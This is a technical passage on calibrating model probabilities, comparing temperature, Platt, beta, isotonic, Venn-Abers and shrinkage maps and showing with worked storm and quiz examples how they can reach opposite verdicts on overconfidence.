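| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| α = 1, β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| α = 8, β = 2 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| α = 19, β = 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With three answers, whether the map raises or lowers 0.90 depends on the pseudo-counts. Two of the three smoothed values are below 0.90, which suggests overconfidence even though the model made no mistakes. With 30 answers, all three values are above 0.90.

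Setting α = β = 1 gives the Laplace correction, which is also the source of Platt's softened targets. It pulls every frequency towards 1/2, which Zadrozny and Elkan considered unreasonable when one outcome is much rarer than the other. In their data, about 5% of people responded to a charity appeal, so they used 200 pseudo-counts, about 10 of them donations, to pull frequencies towards 5% instead. For a group of three people who all donated, the Laplace correction gives 0.80 and theirs gives about 0.06.

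### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction shows how much an isotonic correction depends on a single extra answer. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced the method, and the 2015 paper by Vovk and colleagues gave a faster version that uses a separate calibration set. For each new answer, this version fits isotonic regression twice, once with the answer added as wrong and once with it added as right. The fitted values at the answer's confidence are $p_0$ and $p_1$, respectively.

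Suppose a new answer with confidence 0.92 is added to the eight answers from before. If it counts as right, the top block still contains only right answers and $p_1$ is 1. If it counts as wrong, the algorithm pools it with the answer at 0.90 and then with the block below. The merged block has three right answers out of five, so $p_0$ is 0.6. The plain isotonic fit would have raised 0.92 to 1, but the interval from 0.6 to 1 contains 0.92, so eight answers are too few to show whether the confidence should go up or down.

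One of the two probabilities is always perfectly calibrated, provided all the answers are independent draws from the same source. If the new answer is right, $p_1$ comes from a fit to nine answers with their true outcomes, and the new answer is equally likely to have been any of the nine. Each block's value is the share of right answers in it, so an answer drawn at random from a block is right with exactly that probability. The same reasoning applies to $p_0$ if the new answer is wrong. The guarantee therefore covers the probability that matches the outcome, and nobody knows in advance which one that is.

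To get a single number, Vovk and Petej choose the value whose extra log loss is the same whichever outcome occurs:

$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

In the example this is 1/1.4, or 0.71. Aavola used the midpoint instead, which would be 0.80. Both are below 0.92, so reducing the interval to one number makes the model look overconfident when the interval doesn't support that conclusion.

The merged value is never exactly 0 or 1, which prevents infinite log loss. Vovk and colleagues show that it can't exceed $1-1/(k_++2)$, where $k_+$ is the number of right answers in the calibration set. With five right answers the maximum is 6/7, or about 0.86, so the method lowers any higher confidence even if the model is never wrong at that level. With 998 right answers the maximum is 0.999. The two probabilities converge as the calibration set grows, because a single answer then hardly changes the isotonic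 fit (*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, 2025).

### Shrinkage by imagined observations

The second kind of count-based map starts from the probability itself. Treat an event forecast *p* as a summary of *n* observations, in which the event happened *np* times. Then add *m* imaginary observations at the base rate π, the overall share of events that happen. The corrected forecast is

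$$\frac{np+m\pi}{n+m}=\pi+w(p-\pi),\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+m}$$

This moves every forecast the same fraction of the way towards the base rate, whereas a temperature above 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5. With a base rate of 0.2, the two compare as follows:

| Original forecast | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage, *w* = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
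| Temperature, *T* = 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Shrinkage and temperature scaling both make forecasts less extreme, but shrinkage moves them toward the base rate, while temperature scaling moves them toward 0.5. The two maps therefore move any forecast between those values, such as 0.30, in opposite directions. Shrinkage also corrects forecasts of exactly 0 and 1, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged.

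Linear shrinkage is exactly right when each forecast is a raw frequency from *n* independent observations and the true probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean π and a strength of *m* observations. The smoothed frequencies of Zadrozny and Elkan fit this description quite closely, except that *n* differed between groups. One group in their data had 30 people, 15 of whom donated. Its *w* was 30/230, or 0.13, so its estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.11. A group of 11,637 people had a *w* of 0.98, and its estimate hardly changed. A map with one *w* for all forecasts treats them as if they all rested on the same amount of evidence.

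The added observations correct the forecast, since rewriting a probability as counts doesn't change it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) summarizes a set of confidence values with mean *s* as *s*κ observations in favour and (1−*s*)κ against, where κ is the total. If all the values are 1, there are practically no observations against, and the average stays at practically 1. Adding ten imaginary observations at a base rate of 0.2 to ten that are all in favour would lower the average to 0.60.

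When a model states only a probability, *n* is unknown. Past outcomes can help estimate *w*, but they don't reveal *n* and *m* separately, since 50 observations plus 50 imaginary ones give the same correction as 5 plus 5. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. Thirty observations in favour and 20 against imply the same 0.6 forecast as 3 and 2, so a single yes-or-no outcome can't distinguish the two cases. They use the spread of human forecasts to supply the missing information.

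One can fit *w* directly. A value below 1 means that the forecasts were too far from the base rate, which people usually read as overconfidence, and a value above 1 means that they were too close to it. No positive number of added observations gives a *w* above 1, and with such a *w* the formula can give results below 0 or above 1. With a base rate of 0.2 and *w* = 1.5, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 1.25, so the analyst has to cap it.

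If π is fixed and *w* minimizes squared error, *w* is below 1 exactly when

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)(p_i-\pi)>0$$

The corresponding condition for a temperature above 1 uses logit($p_i$) in place of $p_i-\pi$, so an error at a low confidence counts differently. For the 200 invented questions, *p* is the confidence in the chosen answer and π is the accuracy, 0.805. The model was underconfident at 0.60. That counted against a temperature above 1, but it counts in favour of a *w* below 1 because 0.60 was too far below the average accuracy. The best *w* is 0.40, which lowers 0.95 to 0.86 and raises 0.60 to 0.72, whereas the best temperature lowered both.

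## When must the methods agree, and when can they contradict each other?

People usually fit a recalibration map to correct a model's probabilities. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, use the same maps to measure the error. They fit a map from any recalibration family to the test data and average the distance between each stated probability and its corrected value. This average gives only the size of the error, but the signs of the corrections also show its direction.

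### Binned ECE is a fit too

Using ECE implies a choice of family, even though ECE only compares averages within bins. Kängsepp and colleagues prove that, for any set of bins, ECE equals the average absolute correction made by the map that fits best, under squared error, in one particular family. The maps in this family can jump at the edges of the bins, but inside each bin they have a slope of 1. Computing ECE therefore amounts to assuming that every answer in a bin needs the same correction in percentage points.

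Reliability diagrams usually have bars with flat tops, which suggests a map made of flat pieces rather than slope-1 pieces. The difference can affect the verdict. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.91, the other half have 0.99, and 95% of all the answers in the bin are right. The slope-1 map changes nothing, so ECE is 0. Histogram binning moves every answer to 0.95, an average correction of 4 points, and the model looks underconfident at 0.91 and overconfident at 0.99. The bin's totals can't show which map is closer to the truth.

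A narrow family of recalibration maps may contain nothing close to the true calibration curve, while a broad one can fit noise in the data. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the maximum number of different corrected values that isotonic regression can produce. For 1,000 right-or-wrong outcomes, the maximum is 89. This makes isotonic regression far more flexible than a temperature map, which has one parameter, or a beta map, which has three.

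Kängsepp and colleagues tested this trade-off on CIFAR-5m, which contains more than five million synthetic images in ten classes. They trained three networks on 45,000 images and used a million others to estimate the true calibration curves precisely. They then fitted each map to 5,000 images. For confidence in the top answer, the average distance from the true curve was 2.3 points for temperature scaling, 1.7 for beta, 1.3 for Platt and 1.2 for isotonic regression. A new family of maps did best, at 0.85 points. These maps join straight lines on the log-odds scale, and their bends are fitted to the data. A beta map can only bend around 0.5, but one network's true curve bent elsewhere on a task of telling cats from everything else.

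In another experiment, they recalibrated the networks and then measured the small errors that remained. With 1,000 test images, the beta fit was 0.96 points from the true curve on average and the isotonic fit was 1.30 points away. With 10,000 images, isotonic regression was slightly closer, at 0.60 points against 0.64. The beta map has few parameters, which made it less sensitive to noise in the small sample but limited how much it could improve with more data.

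A method can estimate the total calibration error accurately and still be wrong about where on the curve the error lies. In one simulated example, a binned map was about twice as far from the true curve as a map made of joined straight lines (4.0 points versus 2.0). Yet the binned map gave the better estimate of the total calibration error, because its mistakes happened to cancel.

Fitting and measuring on the same data also tends to exaggerate the error. Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 classifiers and simulated new outcomes from known calibration curves, so they knew the true error. Most methods that reused the data this way overestimated it in roughly 70% to 98% of the tests. Cross-fitting avoids this by fitting a map on some folds and measuring the error on the fold left out, in rotation. Khan and Misri use five folds, as do Berta and colleagues for most of their estimates.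 In Berta and colleagues' tests, the cross-fitted estimates were too high at most about a third of the time and were more often too low, because an imperfect map misses part of the error.

### The average correction

Platt scaling with an intercept, beta scaling, isotonic regression and unsmoothed binning must all give the same average correction on the data used to fit them. Each makes the average corrected probability equal to the observed frequency, so the average correction is the observed frequency minus the average original probability.

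For Platt and beta scaling, this follows from minimizing log loss. Both are logistic regressions, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives an equation that every such regression satisfies at its best fit:

$$\sum_i x_i\,(q_i-y_i)=0$$

Here $q_i$ is the corrected probability, $y_i$ is the outcome, and $x_i$ is any input to the regression. An intercept is an input that equals 1 for every answer, so the corrected probabilities must add up to the number of right answers. This holds even if the analyst forces the two beta slopes to be positive, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* does, because the intercept remains free.

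Isotonic regression and binning replace each prediction with the average outcome in its block or bin, so the average recalibrated prediction equals the average outcome in the data used for fitting. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) applies this to insurance, where it means that the overall price level matches the claims in the data.

If all four fitted maps lower the average probability, they therefore show only that the mean gap is positive, and their agreement is not extra evidence for it. Van Calster and colleagues similarly consider the average irrelevant when researchers validate a medical model internally, because the average predicted risk will match the event rate anyway.

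With small changes to the methods, the average corrected probability may no longer equal the accuracy. For example, with five right answers and three wrong ones, the accuracy is 0.625, but Platt's softened targets average 0.61, and so do the corrected probabilities. Adding pseudo-counts to binning has a similar effect.

Isotonic recalibration can also fail on new data. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) tested it on data not used in the fit. Recalibration clearly improved the calibration of a generalized linear model but failed to do so for one boosted-tree model. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the ECE of isotonic regression on new data approaches zero as the calibration set grows, whatever the shape of the true curve. But the guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes, because halving their bound takes more than 64 times as much data.

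### Where temperature and slope part ways

Temperature scaling has no intercept. Its only input is logit(*p*), so the equation above becomes

$$\sum_i (q_i-y_i)\,\mathrm{logit}(p_i)=0$$

Temperature scaling balances the errors after weighting them by log-odds, so average confidence can still differ from accuracy. For the 200 invented questions from the earlier sections, accuracy is 80.5%, and the best temperature lowers average confidence from 83.5% to about 77%. The model goes from being overconfident by 3 points on average to being underconfident by almost 4.

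Replacing $q_i$ with the original probabilities $p_i$ gives the earlier temperature condition, that *T* is above 1 exactly when the sum is positive. The mean gap has the sign of the unweighted sum, Σ(*p*−*y*). The two signs must agree if *p* is the confidence in a chosen answer, never falls below 0.5, and is either too high at every level or too low at every level. The weights, which are the log-odds, are then never negative, so they can't reverse the sign.

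Platt's slope can disagree even in that simple case. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at 0.70 and 0.90 and is right on 55% and 85% of them. It is overconfident at both levels, and the best temperature is about 1.5. The log-odds of the stated probabilities are 0.85 and 2.20, which are 1.35 apart, while those of the actual accuracies are 0.20 and 1.73, which are 1.53 apart. The slope is therefore 1.53/1.35, or about 1.14. Anyone who reads a slope above 1 as underconfidence would misjudge this model, because the reduction in its stated probabilities comes entirely from the intercept of −0.76.

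There is a general condition for the slope as well. Hold it at 1, find the best shift, and call the shifted probabilities $r_i$. Because log loss is convex, the best slope is below 1 exactly when

$$\sum_i (r_i-y_i)\,\mathrm{logit}(p_i)>0$$

The temperature condition uses all of the model's error, while the slope condition uses only the error left after the shift removes the average. When the shift is large, the remaining error can support the opposite verdict on whether the model is overconfident.

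If the true calibration curve only multiplies the log-odds by a constant, temperature, Platt and beta scaling can all represent it exactly, and with enough data they agree. Shrinkage towards the base rate can still contradict them. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at confidence 0.85 and 0.999, and these are right 80% and 99.6% of the time. A temperature of 1.25 corrects both almost perfectly. But the base rate is 89.8%, so lowering 0.85 to 0.80 moves it further away. The shrinkage weight with the lowest squared error is 1.17, which people would normally read as underconfidence.

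### Example A: storm forecasts

In the next two examples, the percentages are exact long-run frequencies, so collecting more data would not remove the contradictions.

A forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of a storm on half of all days and a 0.2 chance on the other half. Storms follow 55% of the forecasts of 0.8 and 2% of the forecasts of 0.2. The average forecast is 0.5 and the storm rate is 0.285, so the forecasts are 21.5 percentage points too high on average.

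The log-odds of 0.8 and 0.2 are 1.386 and −1.386. The forecasts of 0.8 contribute (0.8 − 0.55) × 1.386 = 0.347 to the temperature condition, and those of 0.2 contribute (0.2 − 0.02) × (−1.386) = −0.250. The sum is positive, so *T* is above 1. To find its value, note that a temperature map turns 0.8 into some probability *q* and 0.2 into 1 − *q*. The weighted errors balance when

$$q-0.55=(1-q)-0.02$$

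which gives *q* = 0.765. The log-odds of 0.765 are 1.180, so *T* = 1.386/1.180, or about 1.17.

For shrinkage towards the storm rate, the weight with the lowest squared error is

$$w=\frac{\sum_i(p_i-\pi)(y_i-\pi)}{\sum_i(p_i-\pi)^2}=\frac{0.515\times0.265+0.085\times0.265}{0.515^2+0.085^2}\approx0.58$$

Like the temperature, this weight suggests overconfidence. Shrinking towards 0.5 instead would give a milder weight of 0.88 and the same corrected forecasts as the temperature map.

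Platt scaling has two parameters for two levels of forecast, so it fits both frequencies exactly. The log-odds of these frequencies are 0.20 and −3.89. The slope is (0.20 + 3.89)/(1.386 + 1.386), or about 1.48, and the intercept is the midpoint of the two log-odds, about −1.85. A slope of 1.48 suggests that the forecaster was underconfident.

| | 0.8 becomes | 0.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frequency of storms | 0.55 | 0.02 |
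| Temperature, *T* = 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Shrinkage, *w* = 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Platt, slope 1.48, intercept −1.85 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The two maps that suggest overconfidence raise the forecasts of 0.2, which were already ten times too high. Isotonic regression, and binning with one bin for each forecast, give the same corrected values as Platt scaling. A beta map can also match these values, but its parameters are not unique, because any two non-negative slopes that add up to about 2.95 fit equally well with the right intercept.

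Platt scaling clearly gives the better correction here, but that doesn't make "underconfident" the better verdict. The slope above 1 depends on the log-odds scale, where the drop from 0.2 to 0.02 is very large, so the forecasts were too close together. On the probability scale they were too far apart, differing by 60 points when the actual frequencies differed by only 53. A straight line fitted to the probabilities, with its own intercept, has a slope of 0.88.

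The temperature makes more sense in terms of the forecaster's confidence in the more likely outcome, and that confidence was always 80%. The forecaster was right 55% of the time when predicting a storm and 98% of the time when predicting none, which averages to 76.5%. The forecaster was therefore overconfident by 3.5 points on average. The temperature map removes exactly that gap but barely changes the much larger error, the excess of storm predictions. In this form the data contain only one level of confidence, so they don't determine a Platt slope.

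### Example B: quiz answers

A model answers equal numbers of questions with 0.60 and 0.95 confidence. It is right on 70% of the answers at 0.60 and 85% of those at 0.95. Average confidence and accuracy are both 77.5%, so the mean gap between them is 0. The corrections made by Platt scaling, beta calibration, isotonic regression and unsmoothed binning must therefore all average zero.

The temperature is nevertheless well above 1. The answers at 0.60 contribute (0.60 − 0.70) × 0.405 = −0.041 to the condition, and those at 0.95 contribute (0.95 − 0.85) × 2.944 = 0.294. A numerical search gives a best *T* of about 1.56, which turns 0.60 into 0.565 and 0.95 into 0.869. At that point the weighted errors cancel:

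$$(0.5647-0.70)\times0.405+(0.8686-0.85)\times2.944\approx0$$

Average confidence is now 71.7%. The model had no average error before temperature scaling, and afterwards it is underconfident by about 6 points.

Platt scaling again fits both groups exactly. The log-odds of 0.70 and 0.85 are 0.847 and 1.735, so the slope is (1.735 − 0.847)/(2.944 − 0.405), or about 0.35, and the intercept is about 0.71. As with the 200 invented questions, the slope and the temperature both indicate that the model's probabilities are too extreme, but temperature scaling lowers 0.60 while Platt scaling raises it.

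Two methods that use the same family of maps can still disagree about whether a model is overconfident, because they can fit the map differently. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature that makes average confidence equal to accuracy, instead of the one that minimizes log loss. For the quiz answers, their rule gives a temperature of exactly 1.

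With a small change to the example, the two rules give temperatures on opposite sides of 1, even though both are fitted correctly to the same answers. If the model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 0.60 confidence, its overall accuracy rises to 80% and it is underconfident by 2.5 points on average. The rule used by Clarté and colleagues then gives a temperature of about 0.80, which sharpens the probabilities, while minimizing log loss gives about 1.51, which softens them.

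Clarté and colleagues found no such conflict in eight combinations of image classifier and dataset. All 16 temperatures were above 1, and the two rules usually gave similar values, such as 1.59 and 1.55 for a network that reads house numbers. The pair furthest apart was 2.14 and 2.28. In simulations where the true probabilities didn't follow a logistic curve, the temperatures could differ by about 30%.

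In those simulations, matching the average gave a lower ECE than minimizing log loss, and Clarté and colleagues consider it the more principled method. However, it does not always give the lower ECE. For the quiz answers, matching the average changes nothing and leaves the ECE at 10 points, whereas minimizing log loss reduces it to 7.7.

### Which error does each number measure?

The verdicts conflict because the numbers answer different questions:

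| Number | What it measures | Storm forecasts | Quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | How far the probabilities are too high on average | +0.215 | 0 |
| Temperature | How much to shrink the log-odds if no shift is possible | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| Shrinkage weight | What share of the distance from the base rate to keep | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Platt slope | How much to stretch the log-odds after allowing a shift | 1.48 | 0.35 |

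For the storm forecasts, the mean gap shows over-prediction, and the temperature shows slight overconfidence in the more likely outcome. The shrinkage weight shows that the forecasts were too far from the storm rate, but the slope shows that they were too close together in log-odds. For the quiz answers, the mean gap shows no average error, while the temperature, shrinkage weight and slope all show that the confidences were too spread out. However, only the shrinkage and Platt maps move a confidence of 0.60 in the right direction.

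Medical researchers often attach fixed labels to these numbers. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* associates a slope above 1 with underconfident predictions and a negative intercept with over-prediction. The storm forecasts would get both labels. These are compatible but can seem contradictory, since many people also call over-prediction overconfidence. Van Calster and colleagues describe slopes above 1 as a sign of risks that are too moderate, and define "modest" risks as too close to the prevalence of the disease. That fits the forecasts of 0.2, which should have been further below the storm rate of 0.285, but not the forecasts of 0.8, which should have been closer to it.

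In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, Stevens and Poppe warn that the calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration. Of the 40 papers they reviewed that used the slope, 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. The storm forecasts show one reason this can be a mistake. The slope would have been exactly 1 if the forecaster had given 0.55 and 0.02, but it would also have been 1 for any forecasts with the same spacing in log-odds, even if they were all far too high.

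It is safer to judge direction by checking whether a map moves each probability towards its true frequency. Berta and colleagues prove that a map recovers the whole average absolute error if it moves every probability in the right direction, even if its corrections have the wrong size. Each move in the wrong direction subtracts from the amount recovered. For the storm forecasts, the true average error is 21.5 points. The Platt and isotonic maps recover all of it, but the temperature map recovers only 3.5 points because it moves the forecast of 0.2 in the wrong direction. For the quiz answers, the temperature map recovers none of the 10 points.

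Real classifiers are usually less problematic than these two examples. In the tests with known calibration curves, cross-fitted temperature scaling typically recovered 71% of the absolute error, and beta scaling 84%.

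## What do comparisons on real models show?

Most comparisons of recalibration methods report only the error left by each method, measured by ECE, log loss or the Brier score, so they don't show whether one method indicated overconfidence and another underconfidence. If a paper also reports average confidence and accuracy, readers can work out part of the answer, because the difference between the two determines the average correction made by Platt scaling, beta calibration, isotonic regression and unsmoothed binning. The paper has to report the fitted temperature separately, because that difference doesn't determine it.

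### One model and four groups of questions

Khan and Misri publish both. They tested Laya, the model that reads a text and a list of options, on 1,065 synthetic questions about support tickets, hardware faults, sentiment and urgency. A language model wrote each text to fit an answer picked in advance, then later labelled the text without seeing that answer. Khan and Misri dropped the questions where the label didn't match the intended answer and sorted the rest by type and number of options. Confidence here is the probability Laya gave to the answer it chose.

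| Group | Questions | Accuracy | Mean gap | Fitted temperature (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 68.7% | −0.054 | 0.75 (0.64–0.82) |
| 12 options | 270 | 72.2% | +0.225 | 4.20 (3.59–4.54) |
| Urgency ratings | 89 | 58.4% | +0.083 | 1.03 (0.75–1.41) |
| Yes or no | 25 | 96.0% | −0.117 | 0.47 (0.20–0.88) |

In all four groups, the fitted temperature is above 1 if average confidence exceeds accuracy and below 1 if it falls short. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and binning must also move average confidence towards accuracy, so the choice of method doesn't reverse the average verdict in any group. The methods come closest to disagreeing on the urgency ratings, where a temperature of 1.03 hardly changes confidence but the other methods lower it by about 8 points on average.

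On the 12-option questions, all four recalibration maps show overconfidence, but they lower the same answers by different amounts. Platt scaling, with a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45, lowers every confidence above about 0.35. It lowers 0.95 to 0.57 and 0.999 to 0.78. Isotonic regression and histogram binning lower the most confident answers to about 0.89. For the 184 answers with at least 99% confidence before recalibration, temperature scaling lowers the average confidence to 83.0%, close to the 82.1% that were right.

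Rounding makes the 12-option temperature uncertain, but every value from 2.25 to 4.20 is well above 1 and leaves almost the same error after correction. The model is therefore judged overconfident whichever value is used.

Pooling causes a much bigger problem. ECE is 0.073 for all questions together, but the average of the four groups' ECEs is 0.143, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the pooled figure. Fitting a single temperature to all the questions gives 2.43, which raises the pooled ECE to 0.173 and the group average to 0.210.

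Even here, the pooled mean gap (+0.027) and the temperature (above 1) both indicate overconfidence, but the correction is too large. Log loss gives so much weight to confident mistakes on the 12-option questions that the fit substantially lowers every confidence, including those on the 681 questions where Laya was already underconfident.

The single temperature improved log loss for the chosen answer from 0.694 to 0.660 but worsened the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.219, so whether it helped depends on the measure. Measures also conflict in regression, where a model predicts a quantity and recalibration adjusts its stated uncertainty. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) found that for nearly every dataset and recalibration method, at least one measure improved and another got worse.

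### Labels for a correction and labels for a verdict

Khan and Misri also limited the number of labelled questions available for each fit and measured the error on the questions left out. To bring the group-averaged ECE below 65% of its original value, temperature scaling needed 10 labelled questions per group, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. From 40 questions per group onwards, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, and with up to 320 per group its error was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

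Judging direction from a slope takes many more labels. For a well-calibrated model, the standard error of a fitted Platt slope is roughly

$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{n\,a(1-a)}}$$

where *n* is the number of answers, *a* is the accuracy and *s* is the standard deviation of the stated log-odds. With 100 answers, 80% accuracy and *s* = 1, this is 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model could then easily have a fitted slope anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, which people would read as anything from severe overconfidence to severe underconfidence. Narrowing that range to between 0.9 and 1.1 takes about 2,500 answers.

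Temperature scaling is steadier, with a standard error of about 0.15 for 1/*T* on the same 100 answers. A temperature fit uses each log-odds value's distance from zero, whereas a slope fitted with a free intercept uses only its distance from the average. Most confidences in a chosen answer are well above 0.5, so their log-odds are farther from zero than from the average and give the temperature fit more information. This precision is the best argument for fitting a single parameter when labels are scarce, although a precise temperature can still describe the wrong error, as in the storm example.

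The ranking of the methods is also unstable. Khan and Misri repeated their cross-fitting with ten random assignments of questions to folds:

| Map, fitted per group | ECE on the data used for the fit | Cross-fitted, first assignment | Cross-fitted, average of ten (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 (0.006) |
| Platt | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 (0.005) |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 (0.008) |
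| Isotonic | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 (0.007) |

Histogram binning was best on the first assignment, but Platt scaling was best on average. Platt scaling's first result is more than six standard deviations above its average of ten, which is hard to reconcile with the small spread, so the exact order is not very reliable. The difference between fitted and held-out error is more informative, at practically zero for temperature scaling but 0.108 for isotonic regression, which had fitted a lot of noise.

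### When noise decides the verdict

ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ a little from the confidence. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, explain that taking absolute values folds negative errors onto the positive side, so they can't cancel. If the true gap in a bin is zero and its estimate has a standard error of σ, the average absolute gap is

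$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

For 25 answers at a correct confidence of 0.84, σ is about 7 points, so the expected absolute gap is about 6 points.

The bias from small samples can be larger than the real error. Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to 8,830 patients and tested it on samples of different sizes from the same trial. They measured the average absolute distance between the predictions and a smoothed calibration curve, which was 13.0 per thousand with 500 patients and 4.4 with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 12.0 with 500 patients. The same bias makes small groups look worse calibrated than large ones when their true errors are equal.

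ECE measures the size of miscalibration but not its direction, so this bias can't turn overconfidence into underconfidence. But it can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, and anyone who expects overconfidence may then assume the model is overconfident.

To allow for chance, Khan and Misri simulated outcomes as if every confidence were correct and took the ECE that only 5% of the simulations exceeded as the chance level. For the 12-option questions, the observed ECE was 0.225, far above the chance level of 0.036. The observed ECE was below the chance level for both the urgency ratings (0.137 against 0.138) and the yes-or-no questions (0.154 against 0.195), so ECE gives no firm evidence of calibration error in either group.

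On the questions with three to five options, ECE was 0.054, barely above its chance level of 0.052. The mean gap of −0.054 is clearer evidence of miscalibration, because its standard error is about 0.018, which puts it about three standard errors from zero. When most errors are in the same direction, a signed measure can detect them with fewer answers than ECE needs.

Two checks for noise disagree on the yes-or-no questions. The bootstrap interval for the temperature runs from 0.20 to 0.88, which excludes 1 and suggests underconfidence, while the chance level suggests that we can't tell whether the model is underconfident. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws 25 answers with replacement from the original 25. Only one of the original answers was wrong, so about 36% of the draws contain no mistakes, and the best temperature for those draws is the lowest value allowed, 0.20. Fewer than 2% of the draws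 contain the four or more mistakes that would remove the underconfidence. But a calibrated model with the same average confidence would get at least 24 of the 25 answers right about 8% of the time, so the bootstrap interval overstates the evidence for underconfidence.

Platt scaling can fail completely on such a group. When cross-fitting leaves out the fold with the only mistake, the other 20 answers are all correct, so the fit has no finite solution. Before Khan and Misri limited the step size to stop the runaway slopes, the group-averaged ECE after Platt scaling was 0.139, almost as high as with no correction. Isotonic regression has a different problem with small groups, and gave every answer in the yes-or-no group a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

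### Deciding when to answer

Many systems answer only when the model's confidence is above a cut-off and pass the other questions to a person. Khan and Misri chose cut-offs that aimed for at most 10% of the given answers to be wrong, then tested them on the fold left out. These are averages over ten fold assignments:

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, original confidences | 6.9% | 13.0% |
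| One cut-off, after a temperature for each group | 46.3% | 10.5% |
| A separate cut-off for each group, original confidences | 45.4% | 10.3% |

A single cut-off on the original confidences has to be extremely high to exclude the high-confidence mistakes on 12-option questions, so it also excludes nearly everything else. Giving each group its own cut-off works about as well as recalibration, which suggests that most of the gain comes from treating the groups separately. With separate cut-offs, any strictly increasing recalibration map gives the same result, because it doesn't change the order of the confidences within a group.

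Neither of the better rules reliably met the target. The recalibrated confidences met it in none of the ten fold assignments, and the separate cut-offs met it in four. With the recalibrated rule, 15% of the answers given to 12-option questions were still wrong. The correction lowers average confidence to a suitable level but does little to separate confident mistakes from confident right answers in the same group.

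These results come from one model and artificial data. An answer counts as right if it matches a language model's label, although a second model agreed with at least 94% of the labels in each set. Removing the 37 disputed questions barely changed the results. In a tougher test, which fitted the temperatures on six of the seven question sets and applied them to the seventh, the group-averaged ECE fell only to 0.099, compared with 0.073 for random folds. The severe overconfidence on 12-option questions is also unusual. Khan and Misri repeated the analysis on 33 versions of the model, and only three needed a temperature above 1.5 for those questions.

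### Larger comparisons

In the tests by Manokhin and Grønhaug, Venn-Abers prediction reduced log loss by 14.2% on average, beta scaling by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. However, Platt scaling reduced it in only 49.8% of cases, so its average must come from large gains in a minority of cases. Beta scaling reduced log loss in 67.1% of cases and Venn-Abers in 63.2%.

Some of the strongest classifiers, including TabICL and CatBoost, usually had better log loss without recalibration. The recalibrated versions were trained on less data, because Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration examples out of the training set, so the recalibration maps themselves may not have made the probabilities worse.

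Manokhin and Grønhaug also recorded Spiegelhalter's *Z*, which does have a direction. It is positive when

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)(2p_i-1)>0$$

This is the condition for a temperature above 1, with 2*p* − 1 in place of the log-odds. A positive value means that the probabilities were too extreme on balance. This measure gives less weight to probabilities near 0 and 1 than temperature scaling does. Comparing its sign with the fitted temperatures and slopes would show how often the methods disagree about whether a model is overconfident, but their comparison of the methods focuses on the size of the improvement.

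*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranks the methods by how much each improved the Brier score on new data. On problems with two outcomes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta scaling did best on average. Quadratic scaling adds a squared log-odds term to the Platt formula, which is appropriate if the scores of the two classes are normally distributed with different variances.

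Platt scaling on the probabilities themselves did much worse, and on the largest set of two-outcome experiments it made predictions worse than no correction.

Histogram binning reduced ECE effectively but often worsened the Brier score, because it gives the same probability to answers that the model had ranked differently. Isotonic regression also merges probabilities in this way, and a version that joins the centres of its blocks with straight lines did better. Choosing a method by ECE alone could therefore make the predictions worse overall.

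With three or more classes, flexible recalibration methods helped only when a penalty constrained them. Structured matrix scaling, which has *K*(*K* + 1) parameters for *K* classes, ranked first on average. It penalizes moving far from a simple map and adjusts the penalty to the number of examples and classes. Ordinary matrix scaling has as many parameters but no such penalty, and it barely improved on temperature scaling. Spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve and penalizes sharp bends, ranked fourth for both two-outcome and multiclass problems. There is therefore a good case for flexible maps when there are enough labels and a suitable penalty, but the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to performance.

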